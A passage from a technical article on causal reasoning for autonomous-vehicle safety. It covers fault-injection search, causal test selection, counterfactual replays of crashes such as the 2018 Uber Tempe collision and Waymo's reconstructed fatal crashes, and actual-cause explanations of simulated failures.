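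The selected faults do show where a brief fault does the most harm. The throttle command accounted for 24% of them, the input to the controller that smooths the commands for 18%, and the obstacle's class after sensor fusion for 15%. None of the faults DriveFI selected corrupted the camera's own classification, probably because the other sensors compensate. Most of the critical scenes occurred just as the car first registered a pedestrian or began to brake. *FaultGene* (2026), which uses a language model to write fault tests, found a similar pattern in October, with bit flips doing the most harm in the control software and the least in perception.

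### What the search may have missed

The simulator can correct the network only when the network rates a harmless fault as dangerous. It showed that 101 of the selected faults were harmless, and simulating them took some computing time. But a dangerous fault that the network rates as harmless is never simulated, and Jha and colleagues did not measure how many such faults there were.

A weighted sum approximates the effect of throttle on speed fairly well over a fraction of a second, and the stopping distance comes from physics rather than the fitted weights. A weighted sum is much less suitable for the obstacle's class, because "pedestrian" and "cyclist" have no natural order as numbers. The effect of deleting a pedestrian also depends on how close the pedestrian is, but a weighted sum only adds the contributions of class and distance.

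The forecast also extends only one step, or 0.13 seconds, ahead. If a fault corrupts the car's record of a pedestrian and the car fails to brake half a second later, the margin may still be positive at the next step, and the network will not select the fault. Jha and colleagues saw single processor faults lead to wrong classifications for up to eight images in a row.

The scenarios were simple too. One of the three had no other vehicle in the car's lane and yielded no critical faults, so all 561 came from the other two. The car never changed lanes. No vehicle followed it either, so needless full braking could not cause a rear-end collision, and the search would always classify it as harmless.

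Engineers could estimate how many hazardous faults were missed by simulating a random sample of the rejected ones. Simulating 3,000 of them would take about 19 days, and even if none was hazardous, the true rate among rejected faults could still be as high as 0.1%. That would be about 295 missed hazards, compared with the 460 found. Sampling mainly the faults whose predicted margin was only just positive would probably be more efficient.

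### Choosing the traffic instead of the fault

Testers can use the same shortcut to choose driving scenarios without injected faults. *Causality-driven Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Guerriero and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool, CART, that learns a causal model from earlier tests. Each test has 16 inputs, including the road type, the weather and the car's target speed. CART takes a promising test, picks one input and uses the model to predict the outcome of do(input = value) for each possible value. It then simulates only the version with the worst predicted outcome, adds the result to its data and relearns the model.

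In two-hour sessions with a driving system called Pylot, CART found an average of 13.65 violations of the test requirements when it started from 100 earlier tests, and 10.95 when it started from 39. SAMOTA, a similar tool whose surrogate models are not causal, found between 8.8 and 9.45, and random testing found 5.25. With the smaller starting set, CART's lead over SAMOTA was not statistically significant. The larger set takes about 15 hours to produce, at the study's average of about nine minutes a test. More than half of the 13.65 violations were failures to cover the required distance in time, which is hardly a safety problem, and no tool made the car violate the requirement about pedestrians in these sessions.

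CART's advantage may not come from causality. Giamattei and colleagues argue that road type could be a confounder, influencing both the car's target speed and how well it keeps to its lane. But the tester sets both the road type and the target speed. If the tester chooses them independently, road type cannot influence speed, and the correlation between speed and lane-keeping already equals the causal effect. A causal model should help more when the starting data come from real driving, which Giamattei and colleagues mention as an option but did not test.

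*Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a causal graph to decide which surrounding vehicles to alter. After each simulated drive, its tool, Causal-Fuzzer, learns a graph that connects the areas around the car where other vehicles were, the car's actions and any collision. A vehicle scores highly if it spent time in areas with strong outgoing arrows. In one scene, a vehicle in the next lane scores 0.73 and an oncoming one 0.04, so the tool mostly changes the first vehicle's route and speed.

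On Apollo, Causal-Fuzzer found an average of 98.4 violations per ten-hour run, against 42.4 for the best of three other methods. When Tang and colleagues made the tool select vehicles at random and changed nothing else, the average fell to 52.6, so the choice of vehicle matters. These averages rest on only two runs for each of four types of scenario, and some of the violations are collisions that another vehicle caused.

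It is doubtful that the graphs are valid causal models. The learning method assumes continuous noise, but every variable is either 0 or 1, and it relates events within a single instant. Tang and colleagues checked the graphs against the recorded data, but did not report removing a high-scoring vehicle and rerunning the drive to see whether the collision still happened. They also did not compare the tool with a simple rule, such as altering the nearest vehicle, which might select mostly the same vehicles.

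The causal graph's accuracy matters less for finding failures, because the simulator tests every suggestion and a poor graph can still lead to real violations. It would matter a great deal if an engineer used the same graph to decide what to repair, or took a lack of suggestions as evidence of safety.

### Checking that the fault took effect

An injected fault sometimes changes nothing, as when a tester delays a command that the robot never sends or loosens its grip on an object it never picks up. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) address this problem with a testing framework for robots that learned to handle objects. They tested two neural networks controlling a simulated two-armed robot on six tasks, such as passing a block from one hand to the other. Their eight kinds of fault include hiding an object in the camera image, swapping two objects in the instruction, changing the friction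 and releasing the block too early.

For each run, EAST checks separately whether the fault took effect, whether the robot met the danger that the fault was supposed to create, whether it broke a safety rule and whether it finished the task. In an initial trial of 1,600 runs, every fault took effect, but in 370 of them the robot never met the danger. In a later comparison, the robot finished its task but broke a safety rule in 82 of 515 valid runs, so a test of task completion alone would have passed those 82 runs.

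EAST selects all its tests before the first run, without using a causal model. It found safety violations in 35.3% of valid tests, slightly fewer than a random choice among permitted faults (36.1%) and clearly fewer than a simple rule (41.3%). However, it obtained valid results for more of the 74 possible combinations of task, network and fault: 63, compared with 53 to 59 for random choice and only 12 for the rule.

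It is less clear how much the faults contributed to these percentages, because the effect of a fault is the difference between a run with it and the same run without it. Tian and colleagues ran 1,600 control runs in which the injection changed nothing, and recorded no safety failures in them. But they count a safety failure only if the robot has met the danger created by the fault, so a robot that drops something unprompted may not count. In the initial trial, five of the eight faults produced violation rates of 33.5% or 34%, even though they ranged from a reworded instruction to altered friction. This may be a coincidence, but it could also mean that the robots break these rules about a third of the time without any fault. Applying the same safety checks to the runs without faults would show whether they do.

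### Imagining faults to identify a real one

A robot in operation can use the same kind of model in reverse, to work out which fault it has. Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, treat each suspected fault as an intervention do(δ_i) and predict what the robot's self-checks would show under it. These checks are simple measurements, such as the number of recognisable points in the image or its sharpness. After each new result r, the robot updates the weight w_i that it gives to each fault:

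- new w_i = w_i × P(r | do(u), do(δ_i)) / (the sum of the same product over all suspected faults)

Here u is the robot's control command. It appears in the formula because the robot can choose a movement for which the suspected faults would have different effects. Suppose the example car has stopped detecting anything on one side of the image, and the cause is either dirt on the lens or a low sun. While the car drives straight, both explanations fit equally well. If it turns slightly, dirt stays in the same place in the image, while glare moves.

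Han and colleagues simulated a spacecraft that navigates around an asteroid by camera. The possible faults were an unwanted spin, a broken lens and a view with too little visible detail. When the fault was severe, every method identified it within 0.4 seconds, including one with fixed thresholds. When it was mild, only the method that chose its own movements identified it. Random movements did not help enough.

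The result is promising, but it comes from a small test of three cases. The method assumes that only one fault is present at a time and that engineers have listed it in advance. The first assumption can fail in ordinary driving, for example when a car's camera has a dirty lens and the sun is shining into it. For each listed fault, engineers also have to produce examples for learning the expected self-check results.

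### A weakness with no single location

An engineer can switch faults such as a broken lens, a stuck throttle or a deleted list entry on and off at specific places in the model. A detector's tendency to miss people carrying sheets of cardboard has no such place, because it is spread across the network's weights, the numeric settings that training adjusted. Changing some of the weights would not isolate the weakness, because it would produce a different network with weaknesses of its own. EAST leaves the weights unchanged and intervenes only on the network's inputs and outputs and the objects around the robot.

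Engineers can still inject the result of such a weakness by deleting the pedestrian from the list. Jha and colleagues do something similar when they compare one of DriveFI's faults to a fatal Tesla crash. The vehicle in front of the Tesla changed lanes, and the Tesla accelerated and recognised the next vehicle too late. They attribute the crash to a design problem in perception and point out that a momentary fault could have caused the same delay. However, repairing such a fault would not have fixed the design problem.

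An injected miss shows what would happen if the detector failed at that moment, but not whether it would fail then or for how long, because the tester has replaced the rule that determines both. To study when and for how long the detector fails, an engineer has to intervene further upstream, for instance by adding glare to simulated images, and run the real network on the result.

The difference can determine whether a car looks safe. On a dry road, the example car can miss any single image without a collision, so a search through single faults would find nothing wrong with it in this encounter, even if its detector missed nearly every image when the sun was low. The finding that brief perception faults do little harm is therefore no reason to worry less about the detector. Other sensors and the next image can compensate for a random bit flip, but low sun usually affects the next image too.

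## Replaying an accident with one thing changed

A tester who injects a fault chooses the scene and knows everything in it. After a real accident, an investigator has a partial record of a single scene and wants to know whether a particular change would have prevented the harm. An executable causal model can answer this with the counterfactual method sketched earlier, whose three steps Judea Pearl named abduction, action and prediction:

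1. Abduction: infer from the record the circumstances that nobody measured, such as the grip of the road.
2. Action: make the intervention, such as a shorter detection delay.
3. Prediction: rerun the model with the inferred circumstances.

Suppose the example car, again travelling at 15 metres per second with the pedestrian 30 metres ahead, began to brake after 1.2 seconds and hit the pedestrian at 9 metres per second. For this delay on a dry road, the model gives an impact speed of 7.5 metres per second. The car had 12 metres left for braking, so its deceleration was (15² − 9²)/(2 × 12), or 6 m/s², which means the road was more slippery than usual or the brakes were weaker.

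The investigator now sets the delay to 0.8 seconds and keeps the deceleration at 6. The car has 18 metres to brake and still hits the pedestrian, at √(15² − 2 × 6 × 18) = 3 metres per second. If the investigator skips the first step and uses the average deceleration of 7, the model predicts that the car stops after 28.1 metres, almost 2 metres short of the pedestrian.

Both calculations are correct, but the first applies to this crash, in which the car needed a delay of 0.75 seconds or less to avoid the collision, and the second applies to an encounter with ordinary grip. An engineer deciding whether to fit a faster processor needs the second kind of calculation, ideally for the whole range of grip the car will meet. An investigator who used it to explain the crash to the pedestrian's family would give them a wrong account of what happened.

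The first step can also go wrong, because an impact speed alone does not prove that the grip was low. If the grip was normal but the pedestrian stepped out at 28.3 metres instead of 30, the car would also have hit at 9 metres per second. In that case, a delay of 0.8 seconds would have let it stop with about 20 centimetres to spare. An error of less than 2 metres in the reconstructed distance therefore reverses the answer. Investigators could tell the two cases apart with a log of the car's deceleration.

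*Extending Causal Models from Machines into Humans* (Kacianka, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2019) uses the notation (M, u) ⊨ [Y ← y]φ, which means that in model M and circumstances u, the statement φ would be true if Y were set to y. The circumstances u, which in the example include the grip and the position of the pedestrian, have to stay fixed when Y is changed.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo travelling at about 45 mph (20 metres per second), with one operator on board to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline of what the car's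 software recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Software's interpretation and response |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
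| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and starts a gradual slowdown |

Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it predicted the path without using the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was crossing the road.

Uber's rules for emergencies then delayed the response. The software counted a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. It held off braking for one second because Uber worried about false alarms. After that second it braked as hard as those limits allowed, but only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it alerted the operator and slowed gradually. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking.

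The speeds in the timeline allow a rough replay. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph. Removing only the one-second pause would hardly have changed the impact speed, because braking within the limits could no longer prevent the collision, so the rule for a gradual slowdown would still have applied. If Uber had changed that rule as well, the car would have hit the woman at between 30 and 35 mph instead of 39. If it had also removed the limit on how fast braking could build up, the impact speed would have been about 17 mph. Local police found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. At that rate it would just have stopped in time, though any delay in the brakes could have used up the margin of a metre or two.

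An earlier prediction would have helped much more. Within Uber's limits, the car needed about 41 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. If the software had predicted the woman's path correctly when it first classified her as a bicycle, the car would have had time to stop. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after its class changes. An engineer would need to run the changed software on the recorded sensor data to find out whether it would have predicted her path correctly early enough.

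All of these replays assume that the woman would have kept walking as she did. Braking also makes the car arrive later. In the replay that ends at 17 mph, it arrives about 0.4 seconds later, and she might have walked another half a metre by then. She might also have seen the car slow down and stopped in front of it.

### What the operator would have done

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

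The model can supply the timing for this argument. To stop in time, the operator had to be braking fully a little over a second before impact. If she took 1.5 seconds to react, she had to notice the pedestrian about 2.6 seconds before impact, when the car was 50 metres away. We can only guess whether an attentive person would have noticed her by then, at night under street lighting, so the NTSB's "likely" seems right.

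Kacianka (2022), in *Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems*, built a causal model of the crash that includes the vehicle, the operator, the pedestrian, Uber and Volvo. In simplified form, its main equations are:

- Software := the output of Uber's code, given the sensor data
- Emergency brake := the output of Volvo's code, given the sensor data, unless Uber's code disables it
- Trajectory := the software's steering combined with the operator's, slowed by the emergency brake
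- Collision := whether the trajectory meets the pedestrian's path

Kacianka leaves open whether the operator could take over directly, only through software that could override her, or not at all. The NTSB's account shows that she could take over directly, because an operator could take control at once by braking, steering or accelerating.

Without any numbers, the model supports one firm conclusion: as long as Uber's code disabled the emergency brake, no change to Volvo's braking code could have affected the outcome. But the model can't show that leaving the emergency brake enabled would have prevented the crash, because Kacianka assumes that the car would have braked hard enough. Nor can it show that better object detection would have prevented the crash, because the model assumes this too. Replacing these assumptions would require measurements of braking performance and runs of the actual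 detector.

Human decisions enter Kacianka's model only as given values. An investigator can set the operator's steering to "away from the pedestrian" and rerun the equations. The model has no equation for whether she would have steered away if the alert had sounded a second earlier, or whether she would have watched the road if Uber had kept a second operator in the car. According to the NTSB, removing the second operator reduced the safety margin, and Uber rarely checked how its operators behaved. Much of what the NTSB criticised about the company therefore cannot be replayed in this model.

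Kacianka treats the pedestrian similarly, assuming that she had no reasonable alternative and so did not cause the collision. The NTSB, however, lists her crossing away from a crosswalk as a contributing factor. The equations cannot resolve this disagreement, which also depends on how one defines a cause.

Kacianka and colleagues had earlier proposed filling such gaps with models from psychology. They converted a description of how drivers merge onto a motorway, including when they check a mirror or judge a gap in traffic, into a form that could be combined with a causal model of the car. They acknowledge that observations of people are incomplete, whereas engineers can monitor a machine in almost any detail. In Tempe, a camera recorded where the operator was looking, which is more than most investigators have, but it could not record how she would have reacted to something she did not see.

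### Putting Waymo's software into 72 fatal crashes

Replays can also cover many accidents at once. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues identified all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, and could use 72 of them. An outside engineering firm reconstructed each crash from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing that Waymo would use the results. The researchers then replaced one human driver at a time with the February 2021 version of Waymo's software. This gave 91 simulated roles, of which 52 were "initiators", who made the first unexpected move, and 39 were "responders".

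| Role | Collision avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit Waymo's car from behind. In the four less severe cases, another vehicle turned left across the path of Waymo's car. In one of these, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. Waymo's car avoided all ten collisions in which it had to respond to a pedestrian.

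The perfect score for initiators is less informative than it looks. Most of these people had run a red light, misjudged a turn or drifted out of their lane, and Waymo's software avoided the crash by not doing the same. Scanlon and colleagues point out that the simulations do not include new kinds of crash that the software itself might start.

The simulations also differ from a strict replay. If the original driver was speeding by 20 mph, a Waymo car that started from the same place at the same time would have kept to the limit, arrived later and probably missed the other vehicle. Scanlon and colleagues therefore shifted the Waymo car's starting position so that the two vehicles would still meet if neither reacted. This is a sensible test of how the software handles a dangerous encounter, but it doesn't establish whether anyone would have died that day if Waymo had been driving.

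Other people in the simulations never react to Waymo's car, even if they braked or swerved in the original crash. Scanlon and colleagues call this generally conservative, since real people often try to avoid a collision. That is probably right for an oncoming driver who would have braked, but it is less clear for a pedestrian who might freeze in front of the car, or a driver who might swerve into the space the car was steering towards. The simulations also leave out most other traffic, because police reports seldom describe it, so hard braking could rarely cause a second crash in them.

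Each crash has only one reconstruction, apart from some variation in the timing of traffic lights. Scanlon and colleagues ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result, which accounts for small variations in the software and simulator but not for errors in the estimated speeds and positions. They acknowledge that the car avoided some collisions by small margins. The simulated sensors perform at their average level, even if conditions at the crash would have made them perform worse. Even without these problems, ten successes out of ten with pedestrians would be compatible with a true failure rate of about one in four.

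### A computer model of an attentive driver

If an automated car hits someone, a regulator may want to know whether an attentive person would have done better. Waymo and Delft University of Technology have developed a model for this purpose, called the Reference Driver (Waymo, 2026). An earlier Waymo model, NIEON, estimated when an attentive driver would react to a danger. The Reference Driver also simulates how the driver would choose between braking and steering and keep revising that choice as the situation changes.

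*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, June 2026) describes the model. The simulated driver generates many possible paths for the other vehicle, at first assuming that it will follow the rules of the road. A measure of surprise builds up as events depart from the driver's preferred and predicted outcomes. When it reaches a threshold, the driver compares a limited number of new plans and picks the one with the best expected outcome.

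In one run, the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. The simulated driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive this, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 seconds to move a foot to the brake, or 1.4 seconds in total. An engineer can change each of these delays separately, which makes the model more useful for interventions than a single measured reaction time.

Schumann and colleagues ran the model 896 times behind a braking vehicle, 192 times with an oncoming car crossing into its lane, and 192 times at an intersection where another driver failed to yield. They adjusted its settings by hand to match human data from the first two situations and left them unchanged for the third. At the intersection, the model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator. Its reactions varied less than theirs, which is unsurprising because every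 run used the same settings.

The model also reproduces human failures. When the oncoming car headed straight for the driver, most human participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. Letting it evaluate ten times as many plans reduced this to 52%. A version with no uncertainty about the other car's future path avoided every collision, but Schumann and colleagues warn that its early swerve looked good only in hindsight, because it could have caused a crash if the oncoming car had turned back. An investigator replaying an accident also knows what the other car did next, and should not give the simulated driver information that was not yet available.

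Waymo describes the Reference Driver as "careful and competent", but the evidence shows mainly that it resembles typical participants in experiments. A regulator might reasonably expect an automated car to do better than a typical person who crashes. The model also cannot show what a particular driver would have done, since individual people vary more than it does.

Like the Chandler simulations, these runs assume that the other vehicle does not respond. The simulated driver makes the same assumption when planning, so it cannot sound the horn and expect the other driver to move over. Schumann and colleagues say that the model still needs to represent how people perceive a pedestrian stepping into the road and the effects of darkness and glare. It therefore cannot yet be used to determine what an attentive operator would have done in Tempe. The same limitation matters for newer cases, such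 as a crash under investigation by the NTSB in which a Waymo car struck a student, who reported minor injuries.

### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

As in the earlier medical example, two models of a car can agree on every experiment and still disagree about a single crash. One equation for each is enough to show how. Let C be 1 if there is a collision and 0 if not, and let U be a hidden circumstance that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An engineer compares old and new software using two possible models:

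- Model A: C := U
- Model B: C := U with the old software, and 1 − U with the new

Both models predict a collision in half of all encounters, whichever version of the software the car runs. No experiment that assigns the software and counts the collisions can therefore distinguish them, however many encounters it includes. Suppose a car with the old software has crashed, so U must have been 1. According to model A, the car would also have crashed with the new software, but according to model B it would certainly have avoided the collision, because there the new software fails only in encounters that the old software handles well.

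When two software versions have different crash rates, the rates usually only narrow the probability that the new version would have prevented a given crash to a range. Suppose the old software crashes in 10 of every 100 encounters and the new one in 4. The new software would have prevented 6 of the 10 original crashes if its 4 crashes all occur in those same encounters, and all 10 if they all occur in the other 90. The probability that it would have prevented a given crash is therefore between 60% and 100%.

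The answer is 60% if we assume monotonicity, which means that the new software never crashes in an encounter that the old software would have handled safely. The 75% figure in the earlier fog example depends on the same kind of assumption.

Monotonicity is a reasonable assumption for the delay in the braking example, because braking earlier cannot make the impact faster if the grip is the same and the pedestrian stays in the car's path. Monotonicity is doubtful for a new detector, which may find people carrying cardboard but miss some cyclists whom the old one found. Analysts cannot tell from crash rates whether this happens, because the rates do not identify the encounters in which both versions would have failed.

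If investigators still have both detectors and the recorded images, they can avoid the assumption by running both detectors on those images. This works until the new detector makes the car brake differently. After that, the camera would have recorded different images, so a simulator has to supply them.

Any chance events in the simulation must also stay the same between the two runs. Engineers can ensure this by assigning a separate random number to each variable at each time step and reusing those numbers in the rerun. If the program instead takes numbers in order from a single list, an extra braking decision could shift the list and give the pedestrian a different walking speed. With separate numbers, the rerun changes only what follows from the new detector, although the result still depends on whether the simulator represents the chance events correctly.

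## Which factors caused a particular failure

A replay tests one change to one crash. An investigator may suspect several factors, such as a slow detector, worn brakes and a wet road, and want to know which of them caused the crash. The simplest test is to check, for each factor, whether the crash would still have happened without it. In the earlier example of a crash on a wet road after a delay of 0.8 seconds, slow detection and the wet road both count as causes under this test, because the car collides only when both are present.

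The but-for test fails when either of two factors is enough to cause the failure. Suppose the road is dry, but detection takes 1.2 seconds and worn brakes slow the car at 4 m/s² instead of 7. The car needs 46.1 metres to stop and hits a pedestrian 30 metres away. With good brakes or a normal delay, but not both, it would still have needed 34.1 metres. Neither repair alone would have prevented the collision, so by the but-for test neither fault caused it.

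The answer also depends on how the investigator describes the outcome. The car hits the pedestrian at 11.4 metres per second with both faults, at 7.5 with only the slow detector, and at 5.7 with only the worn brakes. Each fault is therefore a but-for cause of a collision at more than 10 metres per second, but neither is a but-for cause of a collision.

The test also fails in cases of preemption, where one cause acts first and stops another from taking effect. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example from the philosopher David Lewis. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it first. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy had not thrown, yet Suzy broke it. Something similar could happen if a car's emergency braking system and planner both mistook a shadow for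 a pedestrian. The emergency system brakes first, the planner finds the car already braking and does nothing, and a lorry runs into the back of the car. Without the emergency system, the planner would have braked and the lorry would still have hit the car.

### Three conditions for an actual cause

Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause handles both kinds of case. It exists in several versions, and the one below follows Halpern's modification of 2015. Let M be the structural equations, u the circumstances and φ the outcome. X may be one variable or several. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if:

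- AC1: X = x and φ are both true in (M, u).
- AC2: there is another value x′, and a (possibly empty) set W of other variables with actual values w, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ. In words, the outcome would not have occurred if X had been different while W stayed as it actually was.
- AC3: no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

If W is empty and X is a single variable, AC2 is the but-for test. Preemption requires a non-empty W. In the lorry crash, the planner's brake signal was off. If the investigator holds it off and also switches off the emergency system's signal, the car does not brake and the lorry does not hit it, so the emergency system's braking was a cause. The planner's mistake about the shadow was not a cause, because correcting it makes no difference while the emergency system is braking, whatever else the investigator holds at its actual value.

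In the crash with two faults, the two faults together are the cause, because preventing the collision requires correcting both. AC3 excludes irrelevant factors. Without it, the two faults together with the colour of the car would also count as a cause.

The degree of responsibility gives each factor a score. In the form used for the obstacle experiments below, the score is 1/k, where k is the number of variables in the smallest actual cause that contains the factor, or 0 if no actual cause contains it. The slow detector and the worn brakes score 1/2 each. In the wet-road crash, slow detection and the wet road score 1 each, so the scores don't have to add up to 1. The scores also don't measure blame, since weather can score as highly as an engineer's carelessness.

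### Enough to cause it, enough to prevent it

An engineer who wants to reproduce a failure needs different information from one who wants to prevent it. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, define an explanation for each purpose:

- A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of factors that brings about the same failure when every other factor is absent.
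- A necessary explanation is a minimal set of factors whose removal from the original scene changes the outcome.

In the wet-road crash, the wet road and slow detection together are the sufficient explanation, and either one alone is a necessary explanation. In the crash with two faults, either fault alone is a sufficient explanation, and the only necessary explanation is the pair. The name "necessary" is slightly misleading, because a failure can have several necessary explanations, and removing any one of them is enough to prevent the failure.

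When extra factors can only make a failure more likely, each necessary explanation is a minimal set that includes at least one member of every sufficient explanation, so an engineer can work out one kind from the other. This condition holds for worn brakes and slow detectors, but not for a car steering between obstacles, where an extra obstacle may make the car take a safer path.

### Switching obstacles off

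Elimelech and colleagues apply these ideas to a simulated car on a track with obstacles. A neural network reads lidar scans and controls the steering and acceleration. A search program first finds a layout in which the car crashes. The causal model has one variable for each obstacle, which is either present or absent, and an outcome variable that records whether the car crashes in the same way as before. To compute the outcome, the program removes the chosen obstacles and reruns the simulator, so the engineer needs no equation for what happens inside the network.

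Earlier researchers used the same method on image classifiers, for example by blacking out pixels to find the smallest part of an image that still gets the same label. Elimelech and colleagues show why this method can be misleading when a system acts over time. A classifier receives the whole image at once, but a car that crashes early on the track never encounters the later obstacles. A careless search could include one of those obstacles in an explanation, so they allow only obstacles that the car observed. The unobserved ones still matter to the search, because the car may take another path in a rerun and run into them.

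The output is also harder to compare than a classifier's label, which is either the same or different. In one example, removing the second obstacle still leaves a crash, but at a different place on the track, so the remaining obstacles do not explain the original crash. Requiring exactly the same path would be too strict, because almost any change to the scene alters the path slightly. The user therefore defines what counts as the same failure, which in the experiments means hitting the same obstacle.

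Finally, an engineer cannot remove the width or curve of the track the way they can black out a pixel. These properties keep their original values throughout, so they can never appear as causes.

The exhaustive search tries every subset of the observed obstacles, which takes 1,024 runs for ten obstacles. The guided search has three steps:

1. Remove random sets of obstacles, note which removals change the failure, and estimate each obstacle's responsibility from the smallest of these sets that contain it.
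2. Starting with none of the ranked obstacles, put them back in order of responsibility until the original crash recurs.
3. Optionally, try every subset of the obstacles put back, to find the smallest that still causes the crash.

Elimelech and colleagues compared the methods on 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The table gives the median number of simulator runs and, in brackets, the median number of obstacles in the explanation. These results are for 200 random removals in the first step.

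| Obstacles | Exhaustive | Guided, with step 3 | Guided, without step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 (2) | 237 (2) | 205 (5) |
| 9 | 192 (2.5) | 342 (2.5) | 206 (6) |
| 12 | 1,024 (3) | 335 (3) | 207 (7) |
| 15 | 1,152 (3) | 399 (3) | 207 (7.5) |

With step 3, the guided search found explanations as small as those from the exhaustive search, but it needed fewer runs only in the scenes with 12 or 15 obstacles. With 100 random removals instead of 200, it took 1,261 runs at 15 obstacles, more than the exhaustive search. This was because a poor ranking left more obstacles to sort through in step 3.

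The exhaustive search is also a weak baseline, because it keeps testing large subsets after finding a small one that works. A search that tested the smallest subsets first would need at most 175 runs to find an explanation consisting of three obstacles among ten, about half as many as the guided search needed in scenes with 12 obstacles.

The simple model also has no variables between an obstacle and the outcome, so there is nothing useful to hold fixed under AC2, and the model cannot represent one obstacle forestalling another. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that a model with time steps would be more accurate but would need much more computation.

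### Moving obstacles instead of removing them

An obstacle that barely touches the car's path and one in the middle of it can have the same responsibility if removing either prevents the crash. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, October 2026) therefore replaces the on-off variables with positions, so an intervention can shift an obstacle. The distance-weighted responsibility of a factor is 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between the original scene and the closest scene that avoids the failure by a minimal change involving that factor.

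In their example, removing any one of five obstacles prevents the crash, so all five score 1 under the old measure. After 200 random shifts, the estimated scores were:

| Obstacle | 8 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-weighted responsibility | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

A score of 0.90 corresponds to a distance of 0.11, and a score of 0.36 to 1.78, which is about 16 times as large. The three highest-scoring obstacles are also the ones in the only sufficient explanation.

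Obstacles 0 and 5 show how much the two kinds of explanation can differ. Obstacles 7, 8 and 9 are enough to cause the crash without obstacle 0, yet removing obstacle 0 from the full scene prevents it, presumably because the remaining obstacles then lead the network to steer differently. An engineer who knew only the sufficient explanation would have no reason to consider moving obstacle 0.

Yaacov and colleagues tested the new ranking on 1,500 crashes with 10 to 14 obstacles, using twelve tracks in LiteRacer, the simple simulator from the earlier study, and three in MetaDrive, a more detailed one. The new ranking consistently needed fewer runs than the old one to find a sufficient explanation. They also listed every sufficient explanation for each crash and scored how early each ranking covered them, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new ranking scored higher in 74 of 75 combinations of track and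 number of obstacles. The two tied at 0.41 in the other, a straight MetaDrive road with 10 obstacles. On one LiteRacer track with 12 obstacles, the score rose from 0.10 to 0.45.

These results support the new method as a whole, but they do not isolate the effect of weighting by distance. The new method moves obstacles instead of removing them as the old one does, so part of the improvement may come from trying more varied scenes. The ranking could also change if distances were measured in metres. The model gives positions as fractions of the track's width and length, and a tenth of the width is usually far fewer metres than a tenth of the length.

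### Changing the scene to avoid the crash

To find how a failure could have been prevented, the companion paper by Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues searches for necessary explanations. In one scene, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone does not prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 remain, but removing both 1 and 3 does. Removing obstacle 6 would also prevent it, but this is too obvious to be useful, so the search in the experiments must keep the obstacle that the car hits.

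The guided search ranks the obstacles by responsibility as before, but removes them from the full scene until the outcome changes. The exhaustive search starts with small sets this time, but the guided search still needed fewer runs on average in all 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles. The saving was largest on one LiteRacer track, where the guided search needed 97 runs instead of 447, and smallest on a curved MetaDrive road, where it needed 324 instead of 340.

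Engineers can also search directly for a similar scene that passes, without first asking what caused the failure. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) presents DeCaF, a tool that does this for models in Simulink, a widely used engineering simulation program. In one model, of an automatic gearbox, the engine speed must not exceed 4,750 revolutions per minute. For a test that breaks this limit, DeCaF reduces the throttle in two periods and increases the braking in a third. It then derives a readable rule from such corrections, for example that the throttle should stay at or below 54.5 for the first seven seconds.

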